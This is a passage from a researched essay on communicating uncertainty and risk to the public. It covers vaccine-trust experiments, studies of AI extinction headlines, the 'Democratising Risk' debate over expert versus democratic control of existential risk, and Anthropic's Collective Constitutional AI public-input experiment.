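Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results when they tested Covid-19 statistics on 10,519 people. Giving a range may have made people trust the number slightly less, but it did not affect their trust in the source.

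So an official with a decent estimate should publish the range. It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Statisticians measure unemployment, and their ranges come from a survey method they all understand. Nobody can measure the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and experts' estimates are far apart. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, cite earlier reviews which found that people react worst when uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts. Someone who publishes a range for AI risk would probably lose more trust than the BBC did.

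Stedtnitz and her co-authors also ran the experiment that most resembles the BSE case, because the bad news comes later. In December 2020 they asked 2,165 British residents to imagine being offered a Covid-19 vaccine. Participants saw an estimate of either how well it worked or how often it had serious side effects. Some saw a single figure, some saw a range as well, and some also read why the figure could not be exact. Later in the survey, they all learned that the vaccine had done worse than estimated, at the bad end of the range. For example, the rate of serious side effects had gone from 2 to 6 in 10,000.

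At the first stage, seeing a range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. The only drawback was that, among people who read the explanation about side effects, those shown a range rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale. After the bad news about how well the vaccine worked, people who had seen a range were more willing to have it than those who had seen only the single figure. After the bad news about side effects, the difference went the same way but was not quite statistically significant.

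This supports the idea that admitting uncertainty early helps preserve trust if bad news follows. But the volunteers got the bad news only a few survey questions after the estimate, whereas the British public had been reassured for nearly a decade and so had more reason to feel betrayed. The volunteers were also relatively educated and liberal, and already unusually keen on vaccines.

### Admitting drawbacks

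Telling people something bad is harder than telling them that a number is approximate. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which more than 13,000 people, half American and half Danish, read about a hypothetical vaccine. Some descriptions were vague and soothing, for example calling the side effects "acceptable". Others stated plainly how the vaccine compared with a flu vaccine, including when it was less safe or less effective.

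People who read about the vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to have it, but they trusted the health authorities more. The vague version did not increase willingness, and it lowered trust and made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. According to Stedtnitz and colleagues, willingness was barely lower among people who read the honest bad news than among those who read the vague reassurance. If that is right, even an official who cares only about vaccination rates has very little reason to be vague.

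There is still a trade-off between being candid about a vaccine's drawbacks and getting people vaccinated quickly. Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, argued in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that the hesitancy created by openness is "reason-based", so health authorities can still explain to people why the vaccine may be worth having. This seems plausible, although the experiments did not include such conversations.

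In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive vaccine messages with balanced ones that set out benefits, risks and the quality of the evidence. In one of their two trials, according to The Communication Initiative, they randomly assigned 2,928 British adults to read one of three messages, including a persuasive one adapted from the National Health Service website. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that the balanced approach did not reduce trust, and that people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A health service most needs to reach these people, and the persuasive wording may have achieved little among those who already agreed with it.

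*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that key information was missing. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since people don't always know what changed their minds.

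Talk of uncertainty can also mislead people. For years the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, told people that there was no link between vaccines and autism. In November 2025 it changed its website to say that studies had "not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism, though there is no rigorous evidence that they do. Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna and his colleagues showed American adults one of the two statements. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) reports that people who read the new version saw vaccines as riskier and were less inclined to get vaccinated, whatever their politics. LISAvienna, a life-science network, reports that the study had 2,989 participants and quotes Böhm's advice that anyone communicating uncertainty should explain where the overall evidence points and recommend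 what to do.

This is consistent with the experiments with ranges. A range shows how wrong a figure might be, while "not ruled out" could describe a 40% chance or one in a billion. Opponents of an AI safety law could use the same device by observing that nobody has proved the danger, and supporters could observe that nobody has disproved it.

### Headlines about extinction

Researchers have used similar methods to study warnings about AI. Some critics of talk about human extinction worry that it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. They are less worried that it will cause panic.

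In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in quality of writing.

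The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 in the June one. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In February, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms too. People thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

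One result went the other way. In May, with 3,000 participants, the catastrophe headlines lowered people's ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. The researchers looked for the effect again in June with 4,800 participants and did not find it. The May result was probably chance, but it leaves some doubt.

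Five headlines about catastrophe moved people by only about a quarter of a point, which is also some evidence against the panic objection. That evidence is limited, because people in a survey experiment read a message once, usually alone, and answer questions a few minutes later. They don't see angry arguments about it on television or hear a rival company dispute it, and they don't have to do anything about it afterwards. Months of coverage, or a real accident, could affect them quite differently. Hoes and Gilardi also focus on what people believed about AI, and someone can become more worried about a risk without wanting any particular law. One of their experiments did ask about support for AI policies as well.

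Even if individuals can worry about two things at once, institutions may struggle to. A parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings, and a foundation that funds research on extinction cannot spend the same money studying biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review of research, therefore treats the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from other concerns, but leaves open whether it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

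Critics have suggested that warnings about extinction might distract institutions by feeding hype and investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk (2025)* questions each step of this argument and offers a simpler explanation for why investment and warnings grew at around the same time. ChatGPT made people more interested in investing in AI, and the faster development that followed made more of them worry about extinction. To find out whether institutions have been distracted, researchers would need to look at how legislatures and funders spent their time and money as the warnings spread, which surveys of newspaper readers don't measure.

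## "Democratising Risk": the 2021 argument against leaving extinction risk to a few experts

Many of the warnings about extinction come from a small academic field called existential risk studies. In December 2021, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that this field was too narrow a group to decide which risks humanity should run. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were junior members of the field themselves, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher they criticised most, had founded Cremer's institute and still ran it.

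"Democratising Risk" accepted research on extinction but objected that a few like-minded people, most of them in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, were advising governments on it with money from a handful of very rich donors. By then one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had awarded $196 million in grants for work on potential risks from AI.

### The values inside the definition

Nearly everyone thinks extinction would be terrible, but existential risk also covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and people disagree about what humanity has the potential to become. Cremer and Kemp argued that the field's best-known writers had settled this with unusual values of their own. They called the result the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of three beliefs:

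- Transhumanism: it would be good for people to use technology to become more than human, with much longer and happier lives.
- Total utilitarianism: the right action is the one that produces the most well-being in total, so other things being equal a future with more happy people in it is better.
- Strong longtermism: in at least some decisions, the effects on the far future matter more than the effects on people alive now.

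Few writers accept all of this. Cremer and Kemp described the approach as an ideal type, a simplified picture that no single author has to match, which makes the charge hard to refute. The definitions are easier to check. In 2013 Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe included a future in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that kills everyone, though the two need not be equally bad. Anyone who uses this definition has to accept that a permanent ban on advanced AI could itself be an existential catastrophe.

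"Democratising Risk" also raises a concern about Bostrom's calculations, because someone who took them literally could justify almost anything that might reduce existential risk. He had argued that if there is even a 1% chance of an astronomically large future population, even a tiny cut in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives today.

The evidence that these values are unrepresentative is limited. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some of those are total utilitarians. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men. Neither survey covered the general public, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that nobody knew how many people would accept transhumanism. They also accepted that an unpopular moral view can be correct, but argued that when nobody knows which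 moral theory is right, it is dangerous to let one small group's theory determine which risks everyone takes.

AI was one of Cremer and Kemp's examples. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord ranked AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century, but he recommended research into safe advanced AI rather than delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Cremer and Kemp noticed that researchers in the same field were often willing to stop dangerous research in biology. They suggested that these researchers might simply want AI more, since their ideal future depends on it and not on experiments with dangerous viruses. This may be unfair, because someone who thinks a ban on AI would fail also has a reason to prefer safety research. The complaint is also dated, because in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which they had listed as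 part of the field, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models.

### Measures that create new dangers

Cremer and Kemp think existential risk studies is especially prone to what they call response risk. Firefighters, for example, can do more damage with their hoses than a small fire would have done. The 2024 reissue of *Democratising Risk* as a book chapter describes response risk as the possibility that the field will recommend responses that are "net harmful to humanity" (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

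Climate scientists already include responses to a threat when they assess its risks. Suppose governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles might do little harm themselves, but an analyst who studied only the particles would miss what could happen if a nuclear war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for a long time. The warming that the particles had been masking would then arrive very quickly.

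Cremer and Kemp worried most about political responses to extinction risk. They use the term "stomp reflex" for a government's tendency to meet a crisis by taking emergency powers and escaping public scrutiny, which is related to the "elite panic" that sociologists have described in disasters. Temporary powers often become permanent, and the threat of extinction would be the strongest possible excuse for them. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This correlation doesn't show that the provisions caused the deaths, because governments may use more of them when a disaster is already going badly in ways that the researchers did not measure.

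Cremer and Kemp's main precedent is nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and seventy million people would be dead within half an hour. Elaine Scarry, whom they cite, called this a "thermonuclear monarchy". The government also introduced unprecedented secrecy, which weakened public control over the military and the arms industry. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the secrecy did much to stop other countries getting the bomb.

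In practice, even the president's monopoly on launching nuclear weapons was doubtful. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), cites a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, that for much of the Cold War unelected officers several ranks down the chain of command also had authority to launch them.

A practical argument for giving one person this power was that a missile could arrive in about half an hour, too soon for a legislature to debate. This is the best case for the objection that public control is too slow, but it does not apply easily to AI, because companies take months to plan and train a new model.

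### What Bostrom proposed, and on what condition

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. It was luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

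Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, countries cannot reliably solve the gravest problems they face together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

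Bostrom argues that if the hypothesis is true, only much stronger policing and global governance would give general protection. As an example of such policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officials review anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

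Cremer and Kemp call surveillance and preventive policing Bostrom's "preferred solution", which is not quite fair. Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an "open question", although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He admits that such a system, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", could help despots. He does not say whether its benefits would outweigh this danger, and he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories.

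But their worry about how other people might use his argument is reasonable, because a government that wanted mass surveillance for other reasons could find plenty in it to quote. He published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and presented it in a TED talk. He argues that governments might need to build the surveillance system before the danger appears, because they could have only hours or days of warning. He also says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower imposing order on everyone else would be enough, and he does not require the means to be fully legitimate.

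The main disagreement is over whether people can stop inventing dangerous things. If they can, surveillance is mostly an unnecessary danger. Cremer and Kemp point to the 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on it. Bostrom thinks a determined government could delay a dangerous discovery, but someone else would eventually make it. AI looks harder to stop than weather modification because companies stand to make much more money from it. But training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than glass and batteries.

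### Sharing the decision

Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on policies to reduce existential risk, and a wider pool of citizens to approve those policies before they take effect. They argue that people who share a future should decide on it together, that diverse groups reason better than uniform ones, and that voters block extreme measures.

The first is the argument from consent, applied to all of humanity. It does not require the public to be wise, but it does not settle who counts as the public. An American referendum on transformative AI would exclude more than nine-tenths of the people it affected, and no electorate can include people who are not yet born. Strong longtermists might add that future people have the most at stake and need someone to speak for them. This is a fair point, but it does not give anyone a mandate to do so, and an assembly could easily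 hear arguments on behalf of future generations.

### Whether diverse groups reason better

The second reason is a claim about accuracy, so it can be tested. Cremer and Kemp rely on Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, had already used this work to argue that inclusive democracies should make better choices than the wise few. *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) reports that people have usually taken Hong and Page's work to favour democracy over rule by experts.

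Hong and Page's main evidence was a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The simulation has 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random height from 1 to 100, where a higher point is a better answer to some question. A searcher is a program with three different numbers between 1 and 12, such as 4, 12 and 5. It checks the point four places ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then does the same with twelve and five, and repeats the cycle until none of the three numbers leads to a higher point. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible searchers. In a group, each searcher starts where the previous one got stuck, and the group stops when none of them can find a higher point.

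Groups of nine random searchers reached an average height of 94.82. Groups of the nine searchers that did best alone averaged 92.53 and lost to the random group in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best searchers did worse together because they were too alike. On one landscape, all nine used both of the numbers 4 and 12. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that variety helps because members of a varied group set off in more directions and are less likely to get stuck in the same place.

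Hong and Page also proved a theorem. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets its conditions. Four plans, A, B, C and D, are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Eve can turn A into B and C into D. Dan can only turn B into C, and Finn can only turn A into B. If each person is equally likely to start with any plan, Eve's final plan is worth 0.75 on average, and Dan's and Finn's are worth 0.6875 each.

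Eve is the best of the three, but a team of identical Eves that starts with A stops at B, because none of them can improve B. Eve, Dan and Finn together always reach D. Dan and Finn without Eve average 0.8125, which is better than any number of Eves can do.

This is a real effect, and anyone who has sat on a committee of people with the same training will recognise it. But the theorem needs strong assumptions:

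- Everyone ranks the possible answers in the same order, and there is one best answer.
- Nobody ever makes an answer worse.
- Everyone fails to find the best answer from at least one starting point.
- Whenever the group has not yet found the best answer, somebody in the pool can improve on what it has.
- One person is better on average than all the others, and there are unlimited identical copies of everyone.

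In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found a gap in the theorem and argued that, once repaired, it did little more than restate its assumptions. She illustrated this with a die whose six faces each stand for a different searcher. A team picked by 50 rolls will almost certainly include all six searchers. A team made from the best 50 results of 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be 50 copies of the best searcher. The first team wins because it has the best searcher and five others to help. But a real employer could never end up with the second team, since each applicant can be hired only once.

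Thompson also reran the simulation. Groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than typical random groups, so she attributed the original result to randomness rather than diversity.

Her critics answered both points. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called her objections to the theorem "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant", though he valued her discussion of randomness. Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defended the original explanation. Grim and colleagues tested it by building groups whose members together used as many different numbers as possible. These groups comfortably beat the random ones, so diversity seems to explain the result when measured by how many different methods a group can try. Thompson was right that the theorem has little to do with hiring, but her criticism weakens the simulation less than it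 weakens the theorem.

Grim and colleagues then found a more serious limit. On a random landscape, a searcher that does well has just been lucky, so its success does not predict how it will do on the next one. A real expert can solve new problems of the same kind. So they made the landscapes smoother, giving nearby points similar heights, until searchers that did well on one tended to do well on another. Groups of the best searchers now beat the random groups, but only barely (0.760 to 0.756 in one case). When they let searchers use a wider range of numbers, the random groups went ahead again.

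Neither side can therefore claim a general law. Reijula and Kuorikoski, in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but these models cannot reliably show when. Romaniega proves that ability wins under different assumptions, which he considers more realistic. Cremer and Kemp's statement that gains from diversity "trump" gains from individual accuracy is much too strong.

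The first assumption, that everyone ranks the answers identically, is especially awkward for "Democratising Risk", which relies on the theorem but spends much of its length arguing that people disagree about which futures are good. The theorem cannot help a group decide which risks to accept if its members want different things.

Diversity might still help with estimating the risks. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability when people estimated a quantity, and less when they solved hard technical problems. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is more like the first task, and finding a way to prevent one is more like the second. This is a decent argument for bringing economists, historians and engineers into a field with many philosophers, but a weaker one for letting the whole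 electorate vote on how likely a catastrophe is.

### Majorities and shared mistakes

An older argument for democratic accuracy doesn't require voters to have special skills. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than the individual voters. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each is right 55% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, this rises to about 99.9%.

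But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. So the result depends heavily on whether ordinary people are slightly better or slightly worse than a coin toss on the question, and nobody knows which is true for transformative AI.

Independence is also hard to achieve. Suppose that on four questions out of five, voters judge for themselves and are right 60% of the time. On the fifth, they have all read the same misleading story and are right only 35% of the time. Each voter is still right 55% of the time on average, but a majority of 101 voters is right about 78% of the time instead of 84%. Adding voters cannot raise this above 80%, because the majority nearly always gets the fifth question wrong.

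Experts can share mistakes too. British scientists expected mad cow disease to behave like scrapie, and adding more scientists with the same expectation would not have helped much. Still, under the theorem, a small group can be more accurate than a larger one if its members are individually more reliable. Nine independent experts who are each right 70% of the time will reach the correct majority verdict about 90% of the time, which is more often than the 101 voters at 55% but less often than 1,001 such voters.

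An assembly has some advantages here because its members can hear from several sides and correct one another, but the same bad briefing can mislead them all. Condorcet's theorem, like Hong and Page's, also applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it doesn't cover how much danger to accept for a cure for cancer.

### Whether voters block extreme measures

Cremer and Kemp's third reason is that democracy works as a fail-safe. They think ordinary citizens would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the odds of an intergalactic utopia. This seems right, but most political choices offer less support for the argument.

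The best evidence in "Democratising Risk" is that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition. A famine is sudden and visible, so a government that allows one can expect to lose the next election, while malnutrition is slow and easy to overlook. Voters are good at punishing harm they can see, so they may control AI better if it causes some visible accidents first. But they could not punish anyone after an extinction, which is also the weakness in Dahl's hope that a people learns from its mistakes.

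The evidence on war is more mixed. Cremer and Kemp say that democracy makes war less likely, and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons. But the only country to have used them in war was a democracy. American voters had no chance to object beforehand because their government had kept the bomb secret, and this kind of fail-safe works only if people know what they are supposed to stop.

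Frightened people may also support extreme measures. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and only one senator voted against it. Cremer and Kemp use the act as an example of the stomp reflex. Bostrom predicts that if easily made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If he is right, voters would help build the surveillance state that Cremer and Kemp expect them to prevent.

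Cremer and Kemp observe that many people complain the public is far too cautious about genetically modified crops and nuclear power. They rightly take this caution as evidence that voters care about catastrophic risks. But caution can also do harm. A country that gives up nuclear power and burns more coal will have dirtier air, and coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. By Cremer and Kemp's own reasoning, this harm is a response risk.

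How much harm such caution would do in the case of AI depends on how dangerous and how useful the system is. A public that erred on the side of refusal would be an excellent safeguard against a transformative system with even a modest chance of killing everyone, but refusing a safe system that could cure common diseases might lead to millions of deaths. The history of nuclear power gives some reason to expect voters to reject safe systems more often than they accept dangerous ones, and people who want AI developed slowly should find that fairly reassuring.

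### Objections from effective altruists

Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The movement supplies much of the field's money and staff. Commenters debated the paper at length, as well as whether the movement favoured technocracy without having thought it through.

Some doubted that there was any stable public opinion to follow. Pollsters can reverse a result by changing a question's wording, and many people answer as they think their political side would. This is a good argument against governing by poll, but Cremer and Kemp wanted deliberation, which gives people time to form a view. Experts are open to the same criticism, since Kahneman and Tversky's sophisticated respondents changed their choices with the wording. And sometimes public opinion is clear enough. One user pointed out that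 effective altruists had campaigned against cutting Britain's foreign aid budget when 66% of poll respondents supported the cut.

Another objection was that majorities can mistreat minorities, which is why constitutions limit what majorities can do. None of Cremer and Kemp's proposals would remove those limits. But constitutional rights written for other purposes may not protect minorities from harmful decisions about AI. A majority could vote for rapid AI development that enriched most people and ruined the rest, and a court might find it lawful.

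The strongest objection was that democratic control would starve neglected causes of money. A commenter with a doctorate on democratic theory thought that if a citizens' assembly controlled all the money for protecting the long-term future, funding for AI safety, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would fall dramatically. Even a defender of the paper, who thought this commenter had misunderstood it, agreed that democratic funding would make it nearly impossible to back unpopular ideas that might be important. They were probably right about funding. But a donor who pays for research on an obscure risk doesn't force anyone to do anything, while a government acting on that research might. A society could let anyone fund the research and still require public consent for the policy, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp asked for.

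Several people disliked the word "technocracy". One argued that it combines too many complaints, and that critics should name specific problems, such as a policy that gives the people who run it an incentive to take risks at others' expense. This is sensible advice, but the word is still useful for asking who makes the binding decision and whether voters can remove them. Another commenter, with years of experience around Congress, said that experts who lobby politicians mostly displace other experts, not the public. This persuaded the person who started the discussion that the question mattered less than they had thought.

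One user gave an example from AI. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, Google's DeepMind once had almost no competitors and could be careful. Elon Musk did not trust its chief executive with so much power, so he helped to found OpenAI to spread control more widely, and this began a race. Yudkowsky concluded that worrying about who controls AI can make accidents more likely. The story is a good warning about the word "democratise", but OpenAI gave the public no vote. It added a second group of unelected people, who had to compete with the first.

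### Pressure not to publish

In her announcement, Cremer also complained that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper, which had reached its 28th version. More than 20 people had reviewed it, including about half whom Cremer and Kemp chose because they expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers disagreed politely and improved the argument. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication.

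According to Cremer, these were often senior scholars who feared losing grants if they criticised the movement's central figures. She said she did not know whether the fear was justified, and she named nobody, so outsiders cannot check her account. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied in the discussion that he was sorry to hear it and offered to help fund more work of this kind.

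His offer was generous, but a critic of the movement would still be relying on its leaders for money. The fear of losing funding could do harm even if no donor had ever punished anyone. If researchers keep quiet about a mistake to protect their grants, a government that consults them will hear more agreement than exists. Doubts can stay hidden in a field with only a few funders, even without the official secrecy that nuclear planners and British beef officials worked behind.

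### Later work, and warning signs for AI

Both authors have kept to the theme. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues argued that the governance of extreme climate risks also needs to be legitimate and democratic. In his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp blames a few powerful and secretive groups, including big technology companies, for most catastrophic risk, and wants citizens' assemblies and juries to make many more decisions.

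Earlier in 2021, in *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone had proposed that experts identify in advance the technical milestones that would signal transformative progress in AI. If a laboratory reached one, governments and the public would have some warning and could begin to debate what to do. This is a sensible division of work, because experts are better placed to choose the milestones and the public has the better claim to decide on the response. The plan depends on somebody telling the public when an AI company has passed a milestone.

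## AI companies ask the public for rules, 2022 to 2026

While academics argued over public control of extinction risk, AI companies began to consult the public on the much smaller question of how a chatbot should behave. From 2022 onwards, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all ran such consultations, and Anthropic trained a model on the responses. The results bear on whether lay people can write sensible rules for AI and how much the companies are willing to let them decide.

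### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a written set of principles called a "constitution". During training, a grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. The model being trained learns from many such choices.

In 2023 Anthropic's employees wrote the constitution themselves, borrowing from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Written principles are easier to inspect than the scattered judgments of paid raters, but they also make it obvious who chose them. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post from October 2023, gave developers' "outsized role" in that choice as the reason for consulting other people. Anthropic's partner was the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on public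 input into technology. The organisation's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argued that AI would shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale, so the public needed a say in its behaviour.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the experiment. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had some familiarity with generative AI, for example from the news. In an earlier pilot without this filter, people were confused and submitted off-topic statements, including a rambling one about whether somebody was going on vacation. This gives the incompetence objection some support, although the pilots also went better once the organisers showed people a few examples of what they wanted. The filter also excluded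 people who had paid no attention to AI but may feel its effects as much as anyone.

Participants read statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes they could add their own statements. The organisers supplied the first 21, seven of them from Anthropic's existing principles. By the end there were 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project cut the statements to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a change to the constitution could not achieve.

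### How Polis finds shared statements

The organisers ran the vote on a modified version of Polis, an open-source tool that governments and others use to find out what large groups think. Polis uses principal components analysis to find the two patterns that account for most of the differences between people's votes, and uses these to draw a map on which people who voted alike are close together. It then divides the map into clusters. Here it found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people before the organisers removed invalid entries.

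Polis gives each statement a score called group-aware consensus, which keeps the larger group from winning every time, as it could have with a simple majority vote. To calculate the score, Polis estimates, for each group, the probability that a member will agree with the statement, and multiplies these probabilities. A statement that everyone likes scores close to 1, and one that either group firmly rejects scores close to 0.

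Suppose there are two groups, of 60 and 40 people, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in the group of 60 | 54 | 36 |
| Agree in the group of 40 | 8 | 26 |
| Agree overall | 62% | 62% |

A common way to estimate the probability of agreement is (agreed + 1)/(voted + 2). The extra numbers stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme answer: if only two people have voted and both agreed, the estimate is 3/4, not 100%. The scores are then:

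- A: 55/62 × 9/42 ≈ 0.19
- B: 37/62 × 27/42 ≈ 0.38

A and B would tie in an ordinary poll, but Polis ranks B well ahead because most people in both groups accept it, while A is popular with one group and unpopular with the other.

Neither statement would have got into the public constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, which is roughly what a statement scores when 85% of each group agrees with it. The organisers arrived at this number by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. They were not sure that training would work with a much longer list.

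*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, finds the experiment promising but objects that it still involves a kind of majority rule. The score partly addresses this objection, since 386 people could block what 708 wanted. But it protects a minority only if that minority shows up as a separate cluster. If 10% of each group objects to a statement that everyone else likes, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the statement passes comfortably. People with a rare disability, or members of a small religion, could easily be in that 10%.

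The search for common ground also leaves out the hardest questions. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good above individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty above collective welfare. The groups split over both statements, so neither went in. Most of what remained was uncontroversial, such as "AI should be respectful". A legislature cannot skip every question that divides its citizens, and they would surely divide over whether to accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for large benefits. Huang and colleagues also admit that they did not address conflicts between the principles they kept, and left the model to work out the trade-offs.

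Participants voted and wrote statements alone, without discussing them with each other. Although Anthropic described the exercise as an "online deliberation process", it was closer to a survey that the respondents helped to write. Huang and colleagues thought that real discussion could have produced more considered views.

### What the public's principles changed

About half the ideas in the public constitution were already in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, being easy to understand and adapting to people with disabilities. Its constitution also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often listed things to avoid. Voters rejected "AI should not give advice" and "AI should be an ordained minister". The public's choices seem sensible overall, though the moderators deserve some of the credit.

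Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. On a broad test of knowledge and language, the public model got 72.3% of the questions right and the standard model got 72.4%. On school mathematics problems, they got 85.6% and 85.2%. Human ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness. Huang and colleagues report a barely significant gap in harmlessness, while Anthropic reported no significant difference. The gap was 22 Elo points, which would mean that one model won about 53% of its comparisons with the other.

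The models differed most clearly in social bias. The test uses questions that nobody could answer from the information given, and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype to answer them. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, and the difference was largest for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic called the difference in bias clear but small.

The researchers also compared both models' answers to political opinion polls with those of real Americans. The public model's answers matched those of both conservatives and liberals slightly less closely than the standard model's did, by two or three percentage points. This is probably because the public had asked for an impartial chatbot, so the public model declined to give political opinions more often. It was more likely to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model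 gave a long explanation of why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

None of these tests directly measured whether a model obeyed its constitution. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it thought was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. The team doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors. If the public wrote the rules for an AI, it would still need the company to train the model to follow them, and a way to check that the company had done so.

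The experiment had at least a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research about respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's grants

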